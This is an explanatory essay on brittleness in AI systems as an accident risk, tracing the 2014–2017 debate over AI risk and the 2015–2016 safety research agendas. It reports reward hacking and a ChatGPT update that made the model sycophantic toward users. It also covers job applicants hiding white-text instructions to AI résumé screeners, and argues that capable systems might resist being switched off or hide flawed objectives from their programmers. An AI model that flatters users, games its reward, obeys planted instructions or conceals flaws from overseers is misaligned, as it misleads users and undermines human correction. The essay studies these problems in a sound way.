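# Brittleness in AI systems as a safety hazard

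## What does it mean to call an AI system brittle?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it performs well under familiar conditions but fails sharply outside them. For example, a brittle program might label photographs as accurately as a person does but misread the same scenes in fog. In the 2010s, many researchers took brittleness as a sign that AI posed no serious threat, while safety researchers from about 2015 onward treated it as a source of accidents that grows as people put more systems to use.

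*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "accident" for cases where a designer had one task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results instead. The term has the same meaning here, so it excludes deliberately using a working system to hurt people.

### Training, testing and deployment

Nearly all current AI systems use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual process. During training, developers give a model huge numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. Developers then test the model and, if satisfied with the results, deploy it, making it available for its intended use.

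Testing matters more for learned systems than for ordinary software. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, illustrates this with automatic braking. In a conventional system, an engineer decides in advance how the car will respond to each radar reading, and a colleague can check the code against those decisions. With a learned system, nobody has made those decisions in advance, and the car's responses are determined on the road, after certification. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in an overview of AI safety that engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and show that its chance of failure is extremely low, but have no comparable guarantees for machine learning.

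Much therefore depends on the test score. To get it, developers normally set aside part of their data before training and measure how often the model gets those unseen cases right. The score is an average over that sample, so it is evidence about real use only if the cases there come from the same source. Similarly, a poll of a thousand Ohio voters is decent evidence about voters in Ohio but not in Bavaria.

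Testing a model on a fresh sample from the right source can still give misleading results. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that randomly splitting one dataset can leave the same flaw in both the training and test sets. Suppose a model learns to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray, and sicker patients tend to go there. The marks that identify the hospital appear in both sets, so the model scores well without having learned much about disease.

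Newer systems still have this problem. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) deals with agents, which are AI systems that take actions in sequence, such as running code or changing records. It cites an analysis of six varied benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in which the correlation between agents' rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. An agent's rank on one benchmark is therefore sometimes a good guide to its rank on another and sometimes a poor one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

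### Shifted data, hostile inputs and flawed rewards

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained a system on and the data it receives in use. For example, in 2020 NIST, the US government's standards institute, took 89 commercial face-recognition algorithms that predated the pandemic and were not designed for masks, and tested them on photographs with digitally added masks. The most accurate algorithms failed to match two pictures of the same person about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% of the time with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of attempts with masks. By December, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, some developers had cut their error rates by as much as a factor of ten. Developers can often train for a shift once they know about it, so shifts that nobody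 has noticed remain a hazard.

An adversarial input is one that somebody designs to make a system err, often by slightly changing an ordinary input. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes job applicants who put instructions to the screening software in white text on a white page, which human readers can't see. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scans with AI. The hiring platform Greenhouse reported tricks in 1% of résumés, so the true frequency is uncertain.

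Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward while defeating its purpose. Developers often train models by reinforcement, giving good outputs a numerical reward and adjusting the model to earn more of it, but the reward only stands in for what they want. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and found that it had become sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model praised users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like agreement, so a model can win their approval without helping them. OpenAI judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward (quoted in Willison, 2025).

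Reward hacking fits the definition of brittleness less neatly than the mask and résumé cases do, because it can happen under ordinary conditions. ChatGPT's users, for example, were asking ordinary questions. Reward hacking still resembles brittleness because it involves a measure that matches what people want in the cases they have checked but not in others.

### Lohn's two doubts about the word

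Critics had been calling AI brittle for years when Lohn asked whether the word was accurate. Lohn took it to imply that a component works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and doubted that either was true of AI.

Even within the bounds, on data just like their training data, the best image classifiers in 2020 failed far more often than industries that build dangerous machines allow. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to compare classifiers, they named the object correctly on the first guess somewhat under 90% of the time, and in the upper 90s if any of five guesses counted. Either way, they failed more than once in 100 uses. Aviation's strictest level allows roughly one failure in a billion hours, and its most lenient numbered target is about one in a thousand hours. Lohn calculated that a classifier processing ten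 images a second would need an accuracy of about 0.99999997 to meet even the lenient target, because it would process 36 million images in a thousand hours. The car industry's lowest level is a thousand times stricter than that target.

Lohn concedes that the comparison is a little harsh. ImageNet classifiers already beat people at the task, and engineers can build a dependable system from less dependable parts by adding independent backups or a human who can step in. Still, the gap spans several orders of magnitude, so for many uses it was an overstatement in 2020 to say that AI systems work well under familiar conditions.

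Lohn also doubts that performance falls suddenly. Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten levels of severity each. Five standard neural networks then classified the results with no retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually. Under one kind of blur, it fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small blocked patches, resembling snow, reduced accuracy more than one big patch covering the same area. Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. Its accuracy fell more than that of human transcribers on real noisy recordings, but neither collapsed. The system got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of recordings of people reading aloud, against 5.0% for the humans, and 21.6% wrong on the noisy recordings, against 11.8% for the humans.

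This is good evidence that performance does not drop suddenly at the edge of the training data, at least for blur, noise and accents. However, Lohn did not run the image test on people, so the claim that the decline is not starkly different from a human one rests on other researchers' comparisons and on the speech figures. The smooth curve is also an average over a thousand pictures. For any single picture, the network's first guess is right until, at some level of blur, it becomes wrong, so a person relying on that one answer sees no gradual decline. Some changes, such as adding a mask to a face, are not gradual either. Brittleness is better thought of as a matter of degree, depending on how good performance is inside the familiar range and how steeply it drops outside it.

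### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, which is what benchmarks usually measure. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it is able to do across repeated runs and changed conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a very capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be reliable within its limits.

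One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes when an agent attempts the same task several times. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Two agents can both score 50% on a benchmark but differ widely in consistency. Suppose one solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each task. The first has an average consistency of 1, and the second's is near 0 over many runs. A leaderboard would rank them equally, but a user could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, while experience wouldn't help predict when the second will fail.

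Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents involving software for decades, argues that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither implies the other.

Her main example of an unsafe system made of reliable parts is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its descent. When its landing legs unfolded, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated these signals as a touchdown, as required, and shut off the descent engines too early. Both the legs and the software worked, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

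A complete system can be reliable and still unsafe. The lander doesn't show this, because it failed as a whole, but Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product year after year while releasing toxic material into its surroundings.

The opposite combination is a system that fails often but fails by stopping. A delivery robot that halts whenever its camera gives a doubtful reading might abandon half its deliveries but never run into anyone. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. It requires a safe state to fall back on, which doesn't always exist. As Lohn notes, a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger; it has to swerve or hold its course.

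Reliability and safety can even conflict. In Leveson's example, stronger walls make a pressurised tank burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning products, uses the same example and suggests adding a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets too high, which makes even a tank with thinner walls safer. The chapter likewise advises designers of AI systems to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and to arrange the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do little harm.

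### Expected harm

Risk analysts commonly multiply how likely an accident is by how bad it would be. For AI systems it helps to split the likelihood into parts:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure × share of failures not caught × harm per uncaught failure

The number of uses is how many times the system acts or answers, across all its copies and users. The chance of failure is the probability that a single use goes wrong in real conditions, rather than in tests. The share of failures not caught is the fraction that neither the system's safeguards nor its human supervisors stop before damage is done. It includes silent failures, which neither the system nor a supervisor notices when they happen. The harm per uncaught failure is the average damage an uncaught failure does.

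Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year and gets one in a thousand wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. If checks catch nine in ten of them, 100 get through, and at $50 each the expected harm is $5,000 a year. The robot that stops when in doubt fails often, but almost none of its failures go uncaught, so it can be unreliable and still safe. Capability is not one of the factors multiplied here, though it affects how many jobs people hand over and how much is at stake in them. These factors also change as a system becomes more widely used.

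Car makers use a rougher version of the same idea. Their safety standard grades each hazard by severity, exposure (how likely the situation is) and controllability (how easily a driver can still prevent the harm). The strictest requirements apply only to hazards with the worst grade on all three. Lohn observes that automation moves parts of a car into stricter categories, even though the parts themselves haven't changed, because the driver is less available to step in.

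The formula's weak point is its last factor, because an average can hide a rare but very costly error. Suppose one of those 100 uncaught refund errors wipes out a customer database at a cost of $1 million. Expected harm rises from $5,000 to about $1,005,000, and a trial of a few thousand refunds would almost certainly not have revealed the problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as common among agents. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

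## Why did brittleness look like a reason not to worry?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from machines that outthink people in nearly every field. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Many people who built AI systems disagreed, partly because their systems kept breaking. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a Popular Science article that described these researchers as people who "grapple with making systems that work at all, much less work too well".

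Four researchers, Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni, Pedro Domingos and Alan Bundy, made the case for calm in public between 2014 and 2017. Their case combines three claims that readers often run together:

- Narrow, brittle systems show that general AI, meaning a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, is far off.
- When such systems fail, they hurt individuals and not humanity.
- People will not entrust much to products that fail.

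Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### The systems they had in view

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, wrote that malevolent AI was probably centuries away. He thought it would take spectacular luck to get AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. A Roomba can find its way around rearranged furniture and circle over a dirty patch until it is clean, but it treats a person as one more obstacle. Brooks saw a similar gap in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A network could pick out pictures of cats without understanding what a cat is or when its knowledge applied. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, had some of the general knowledge that a Roomba lacked, but combining the two was so hard that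 almost nobody was trying.

Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, was thinking of online services and medical software. He told Worrall (2015), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, that a simple algorithm could learn from patient records to diagnose breast cancer better than trained doctors, but that common sense was extremely difficult for machines to acquire. Ernest Davis reviewed Domingos's book in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015). He called the book often misleading but agreed that computers would not develop their own goals and exterminate people.

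Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had been arguing since 2014 against fears that AI would exterminate humanity. When Scientific American interviewed Etzioni for *AI Is Not out to Get Us* in October 2016, the most famous AI system was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Etzioni called such programs "narrow savants" and cited a contest in which the institute had promised $50,000 for software that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60%, even though the test used only multiple-choice questions. The best programs searched science texts for words that occur together. Asked which of a plastic spoon, a wooden fork and an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could choose the bat because "iron" appears near "electricity" more often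 than "plastic" does.

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, relied on four examples: AlphaGo, Watson, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and Boss, a self-driving car that won a 2007 contest run by a US defence agency. None of them could do any of the others' jobs, and Deep Blue couldn't move its own pieces. Bundy dated the text 15 June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo's victory.

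### Did narrow systems show that general AI was far off?

Brooks (2017) argued that people who heard about a machine's success at one task credited it with much wider competence than it had. If a person says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we rightly assume that the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling software of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer either question.

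Brooks and Bundy also doubted that faster computers would close the gap. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and Brooks said the advance came mainly from working out the equations. Bundy added that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine can advance greatly along one without advancing along the others. Researchers had pursued general AI since a conference in 1956, and Bundy had seen too many cycles of hype to expect the latest one to produce it.

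Communications of the ACM, which had published the paper, later printed an objection from a reader, Myriam Abramson, and Bundy's reply. Abramson argued that four programs could not represent a field in which deep learning was approaching human performance in vision and speech. She added that the programs were narrow by design, so their narrowness proved nothing about the threat from AI. Bundy answered that AI systems were narrow because nobody had yet managed to build a general one, and that Abramson was extrapolating from narrow successes, as the paper had warned people would.

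In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Brooks had cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, often 15 to 25 years ahead, and had concluded that everybody was guessing. MIRI quoted a response from Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the review. Sotala argued that if nobody knows when human-level AI will come, nobody can be confident that it is far off. MIRI compared Brooks to someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed flying machines. That person could reasonably doubt that one would fly within 60 years, but had no basis for saying it would take centuries.

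MIRI also argued that a distant danger could still be worth working on now, because making general AI safe might take longer than building it. If general AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250, unsafe AI could arrive 50 years before the safe version.

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of AI, on Etzioni's behalf, asked 193 of its fellows when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable future, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

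In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni's survey had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers had asked about threats, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni responded that the two sides still differed on many details and that time would tell.

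### What had changed by 2026

Much of the evidence for the long wait is now out of date. A single general-purpose language model can read a book chapter and answer questions about it, which Etzioni said no program could do. It can also pass an eighth-grade science test and answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Current models write and correct much longer programs. Bundy expected a "zoo" of machines, each suited to its own task, but people now use the same model for legal drafting, code and homework. Abramson's letter barely explained how general systems would come about, but it was closer to what happened than Bundy's reply was.

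In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits having had no idea in 2018 that language models would be the next big thing. Brooks grants that coding assistants have made real progress but still calls coding a narrow field.

The doubts about robots have proved more accurate. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home with its steps and clutter. He added that nobody had convincingly demonstrated a robot that could repeatedly help an old person out of bed. In November 2026, Robohub covered AI100, an expert report that lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) as an open grand challenge. The surveyed fellows were also right about the first ten years, since no system had met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence by March 2026.

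In 2014, brittleness was good evidence that existing systems lacked general intelligence, but it was poor evidence about how soon broader systems would arrive. Language models later became general while remaining brittle. When Brooks first used ChatGPT, for a programming job, its detailed instructions relied on plausibly named functions that did not exist. Lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a model had made up. Models with these faults were already useful for a very wide range of work.

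### Harm to individuals and harm to humanity

Bundy puts more weight on who gets hurt, arguing that any threat from AI comes from machines that are "too dumb", and that such machines endanger individual people but not humanity. The harm begins when people see a program beat everyone at Go, wrongly assume it must be clever in other ways, as a human champion might be, and use similar systems for jobs outside their range. A diagnostic program might then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover. A self-driving car had already crashed in a situation nobody had anticipated.

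Bundy wanted designers to take responsibility for this by giving each system a model of its own scope and limits, so that it can warn users when they need human help or should not use it at all. He also wanted systems to explain their reasoning in terms that users can follow, and engineers to develop better ways to verify software whose behaviour is so open-ended. The warnings are hard to provide because a program that mistakes an unfamiliar disease for a familiar one has no obvious point at which to issue one.

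Domingos had made a similar complaint in April 2015. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark that computers are "too stupid and they've already taken over the world", and lists misinterpreted instructions among the valid concerns about AI. Domingos saw more intelligence as the remedy, arguing in Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* that people are better off with smarter computers because computers already make many decisions for them.

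Both men therefore already treated brittleness as a hazard, but also used it to argue that people feared the wrong thing. Bundy read a 2015 article by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz the same way, saying that all the threats it listed came from AI being too dumb.

Bundy allowed one exception, that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people let it unleash weapons of mass destruction. He thought the United States had come close to this with the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983. Under that plan, satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would shoot the missiles down within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check the alarm. Earlier warning systems had raised false alarms over a moonrise and a flock of geese, but with those systems a person could stop any retaliation. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the new system would most likely raise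 a false alarm and set off the war it was meant to prevent. Bundy recalls that British defence scientists working on the project admitted that they agreed.

A campaigner wrote this account of the campaign, and it does not explain how firing lasers at non-existent missiles would start a war. The exception still weakens Bundy's general claim. A sensor that mistakes the moon for a missile is equally brittle whether or not a person checks its alarms, but the check affects how many of its errors are caught and how much damage the others do. Brittleness therefore puts no upper limit on harm, which depends heavily on what people connect a system to and how fast it acts.

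*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons in general. Poorly designed weapons facing each other could rapidly turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe without being intelligent. Domingos, by contrast, told Worrall that banning robots from the battlefield would be a huge mistake, because they don't get angry or frightened. That may give them an advantage over soldiers, but it doesn't prevent them from acting on a false alarm.

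MIRI used a financial example to answer Brooks's assumption that a dangerous AI would have to be malevolent. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The software had no malice, and despite the fault it kept trading efficiently in a way its programmers had not intended. The loss fell on one company, so the case is not evidence of a threat to humanity, but it shows that a program can be badly wrong and still work well enough to do large-scale damage.

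Brooks's 2017 essay rejects the extreme version of this worry, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips takes over the world's resources. Brooks argues that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. But Brooks also warns in the essay against assuming that a machine that performs one task well understands it as a person would. And even a machine that understood the harm might not avoid it.

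### Would people trust a machine that fails?

Some of the four writers' remarks suggest that people will refuse to entrust much to unreliable products, though none says so outright. Etzioni disliked the idea of cars with no steering wheel or brake pedal and preferred a car that brakes for a driver who falls asleep. Brooks expected new machines to spread slowly, since cars stay on the road for decades and some factories still run PCs on software from 1990. Society would therefore encounter mildly troublesome machines long before very dangerous ones and would have time to adjust.

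Brooks also noted that software spreads differently. A company like Facebook can release new features almost hourly and withdraw any that fail, at almost no cost. Chatbots and coding agents are software too, so the slow replacement of cars and factory equipment does little to delay their spread.

Etzioni was cautious about cars because he knew how computer vision works. Bundy complained that most people lack that kind of knowledge and trust a machine with too much because it is brilliant at one thing. Domingos thought that stupid computers were already running much of the world. If Bundy and Domingos are right, people give brittle systems important jobs anyway, although neither writer offered data on how much trust people withdraw after a failure.

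## How did the agendas of 2015 and 2016 make brittleness an accident risk?

The safety agendas of 2015 and 2016 largely agreed with Brooks, Etzioni, Domingos and Bundy about how limited AI was, but drew a different conclusion because they considered where companies and armies planned to use it. A vision system's occasional absurd mistake is harmless when the system is sorting holiday photographs, but can kill someone when it is steering a car.

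### Three documents from 2015

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) came first. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had a draft ready by 23 January, and it became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They divided the work of making AI robust into four areas:

- verification, or proving that a system has certain formal properties
- validity, or making sure that a system with those properties doesn't still do unwanted things
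- security, or keeping outsiders from manipulating it
- control, or keeping people able to correct it once it is running

A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirement ψ". Such a proof can be correct and still fail to prevent harm, because the assumption may be false in the real world. For example, engineers might prove that a robot will never fall downstairs as long as its floor sensor works, but the sensor may get dirty. The requirement may also be a poor description of what people want. In Russell and colleagues' example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its own container and cleans up the same dirt repeatedly. Nobody can prove that the requirement itself is right, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

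Russell and colleagues listed near-term and long-term work in each area. For control, the near-term work includes finding good ways for a self-driving car to hand over to its driver. The long-term work concerns very capable systems, which would have a reason to stop people from switching them off before they finished a task. They thought that few researchers could confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, and compared modest spending on research to buying home insurance.

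On 26 January, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), the president and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, posted *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A later version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, appeared in Communications of the ACM that October. They doubted that a machine could redesign itself into a superintelligence, because this would conflict with what computer scientists know about the limits of computation. But they also wrote that a system controlling large weapons or much of the financial markets without careful human oversight "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

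They named five nearer-term risks: programming bugs, cyberattacks, instructions taken too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wages. Under bugs they included the difficulty of getting a system to behave well in situations nobody foresaw. They suggested, as one remedy, a second process that watches the system and steps in when its behaviour departs from what the designers intended. As examples of confused handovers, they cited airline accidents linked to misunderstandings when pilots took over from an autopilot.

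Bundy cited this article as showing that the threats came from AI being too dumb. That is a fair reading of most of the list, but Dietterich and Horvitz also urged computer scientists to keep studying how people might lose control of intelligent machines, even if the risk was very small and distant.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student in machine learning, asked in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) whether AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and whether it also deserves extra precautions. Steinhardt thought AI already deserved as much as a bridge and wasn't getting it. Learned models were opaque, "fragile", and hard to divide into parts that engineers could manage separately, and nobody could predict where they would work. One program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% on another that looked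 much the same.

Steinhardt was more tentative about extra precautions, and set a standard that Bundy might have accepted. A system that harms a few people creates a legal liability, but only a risk of global damage justifies a major effort. Steinhardt thought several dangers might meet this standard, including malfunctioning autonomous weapons, opaque systems like those involved in the 2010 "Flash Crash" on the US stock market, and highly capable systems with goals that are too narrow. A system can learn from the wrong predictions that false beliefs produce, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values.

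### The five problems

Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. In it, Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harm that the designers did not intend, so an accident requires neither malice nor a clever machine. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

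Designers may give a system the wrong objective, so that it would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. One result is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase if that is quicker, because its objective gives the vase no value. A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything it might ruin. The other is reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes.

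Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings. If the penalty depended on how the room looked at the start, the robot would resist all change, including changes made by people. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing would be better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising the robot for having influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence depends on how precisely an agent can control what happens, so a button that cuts off power to a million houses would count for no more than a light switch.

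In other cases, designers know the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. The ideal measure of the robot's work might be how happy someone would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Designers therefore use signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested showing a learning program its reward on a random 10% of attempts and seeing whether it learned nearly as fast as when it saw the reward every time.

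Finally, harm may come from the learning process even when the objective is right. A robot has to experiment to learn, and it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper calls the problem of preventing such accidents "safe exploration." Engineers can write fixed rules against known dangers, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but a system running a power grid could fail in too many ways for that to work. The remaining problem is robustness to distribution shift. For example, the robot might clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked on factory floors, with no sign that it is making a mistake.

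Of the five problems, distribution shift is the closest to what people usually mean by brittleness. Sorting the problems by cause helps to choose a remedy. Training the robot in more kinds of building might protect the office floor, but it wouldn't protect the vase, because the robot would still have no reason to avoid breaking it.

### Three trends that would make accidents worse

Many of these problems did little harm in 2016. If an advertising system had an obviously faulty objective, its owners lost some revenue until they noticed and replaced it. Amodei and colleagues expected three trends to make accidents matter more.

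"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described three trends that made accidents a more pressing concern. The first was the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions affect the situations it meets next. The second was a move towards more complex agents and environments. A complex environment contains more things to damage, and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. The paper suggested that this might explain why so few people had studied these problems. The third was increasing autonomy. A speech-recognition system that only gives its output to a person can do limited harm, while a system that controls an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct.

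Complexity increases expected harm mainly by making failures more likely, and autonomy increases it by raising the share of failures that nobody catches. By 2026 all three trends were well advanced in agents built on language models.

### Why the authors set superintelligence aside

Much of the public discussion of AI accidents in 2016 concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives. Amodei and colleagues thought these scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that the case for safety research didn't depend on them. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing their paper, Olah also called for grounding concerns in real machine-learning research.

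Many AI researchers were also tired of the subject. Conn (2016) recalls in *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, that speakers at four White House symposia that summer often insisted that talks cover only short-term issues. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum replied that it might be worth debating which concern deserved more attention if the two were fundamentally distinct, implying they were not.

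*Concrete Problems* avoided the dispute by choosing faults that could occur in both weak and powerful systems. MIRI's agenda for machine-learning systems, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), was published later that year and describes a powerful system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease and plans to build so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere. The cleaning robot breaks the vase because its objective also leaves out most of what people care about. A researcher worried about household robots and one worried about superintelligence could therefore run the same experiments.

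The two groups might not accept the same solutions, however. Taylor and colleagues consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system doesn't know something it could find out. The "trip wire" that Amodei and colleagues describe has this weakness. Designers deliberately leave a loophole in the reward and stop the system if it uses the loophole. That would catch a simple agent, but a more capable one might recognise the trap, avoid it and cause harm elsewhere that is harder to notice.

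### What MIRI and Dietterich added

Much of MIRI's earlier agenda dealt with the theory of designing highly reliable reasoning systems. The new one started from the premise, stated in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, that future general AI may have much in common with existing machine learning. Its eight topics include systems that stop once a task is done well enough and systems that detect when their training data leaves a question open. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from Dietterich about the second topic. A program in his laboratory had learned to distinguish types of bug on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. It was relying on the size of the air bubbles in the slides, because the researchers had prepared the slides for different types on different days.

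The main addition in Taylor and colleagues' agenda was the argument that greater capability can make a system with a flawed objective worse, whereas Domingos had presented more intelligence as the remedy for stupid computers. For example, if a program is rewarded for its score in a video game and finds a glitch that gives very high scores, it will use the glitch and stop playing as the programmers intended. Smarter programs are better at finding glitches. A system that understood its programmers might even have an incentive to hide the flaw, because they would want to repair it.

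Dietterich dealt most directly with brittleness. Dietterich's 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of AI, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), begins with the field's recent progress. Google's speech recogniser got 23% of words wrong in 2013 and 8% in 2015. The best image classifiers failed to include the right label among their top five guesses 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 6.7% in 2014. Results like these were encouraging people to try AI in cars, surgery, stock trading, power grids and weapons, where its remaining errors would do much more harm. Dietterich argued that the technology was not yet robust enough for any of these uses.

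Dietterich also gave reasons why engineers can't remove brittleness simply by building a complete model of the world. Nobody can list every condition that an action depends on. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs not to have a potato in its tailpipe. A fuller model also needs more data. In Dietterich's rough formula,

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

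so a model of everything would need an extremely large training set. Every AI system therefore has to act on an incomplete picture, and Dietterich looked for ways to make that safer. One is to screen each input and decline to answer if it looks too unlike the training examples. Another is to combine methods that fail in different places. SATzilla, a program that chooses among several ways of solving logic problems, solved 92% of a test set within the time limit, while the best single method solved 80%. Dietterich did not think such ideas were enough for autonomous weapons and supported a treaty banning them, partly because a single flaw might be copied across a whole robot force.

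### Which premise changed

The reassuring and alarming arguments start from the same description of AI systems:

| | Reassuring argument | Alarming argument |
|---|---|---|
| What are the systems like? | Good at narrow tasks and unreliable outside them | The same |
| What will people do with them? | Hold back until they work well | Give them more to do as average performance improves |
| How much harm can a failure do? | Little, because the machine isn't very intelligent | As much as the things it controls allow |
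| What would help? | More intelligence | Robustness, before people rely on the system |

The main premise that changes concerns whether people will reject unsafe systems, and not all the critics had assumed they would. Bundy and Domingos already thought that people trusted machines with too much. Etzioni had come closer to that assumption in 1994, when he and Daniel Weld wrote that "society will reject autonomous agents" without a credible way of making them safe. Russell and colleagues quote that sentence as a reason for safety research. The research is worth doing whether or not the prediction is right, because companies need it to sell their products if people reject unsafe systems, and it is needed to prevent deaths if people accept them.

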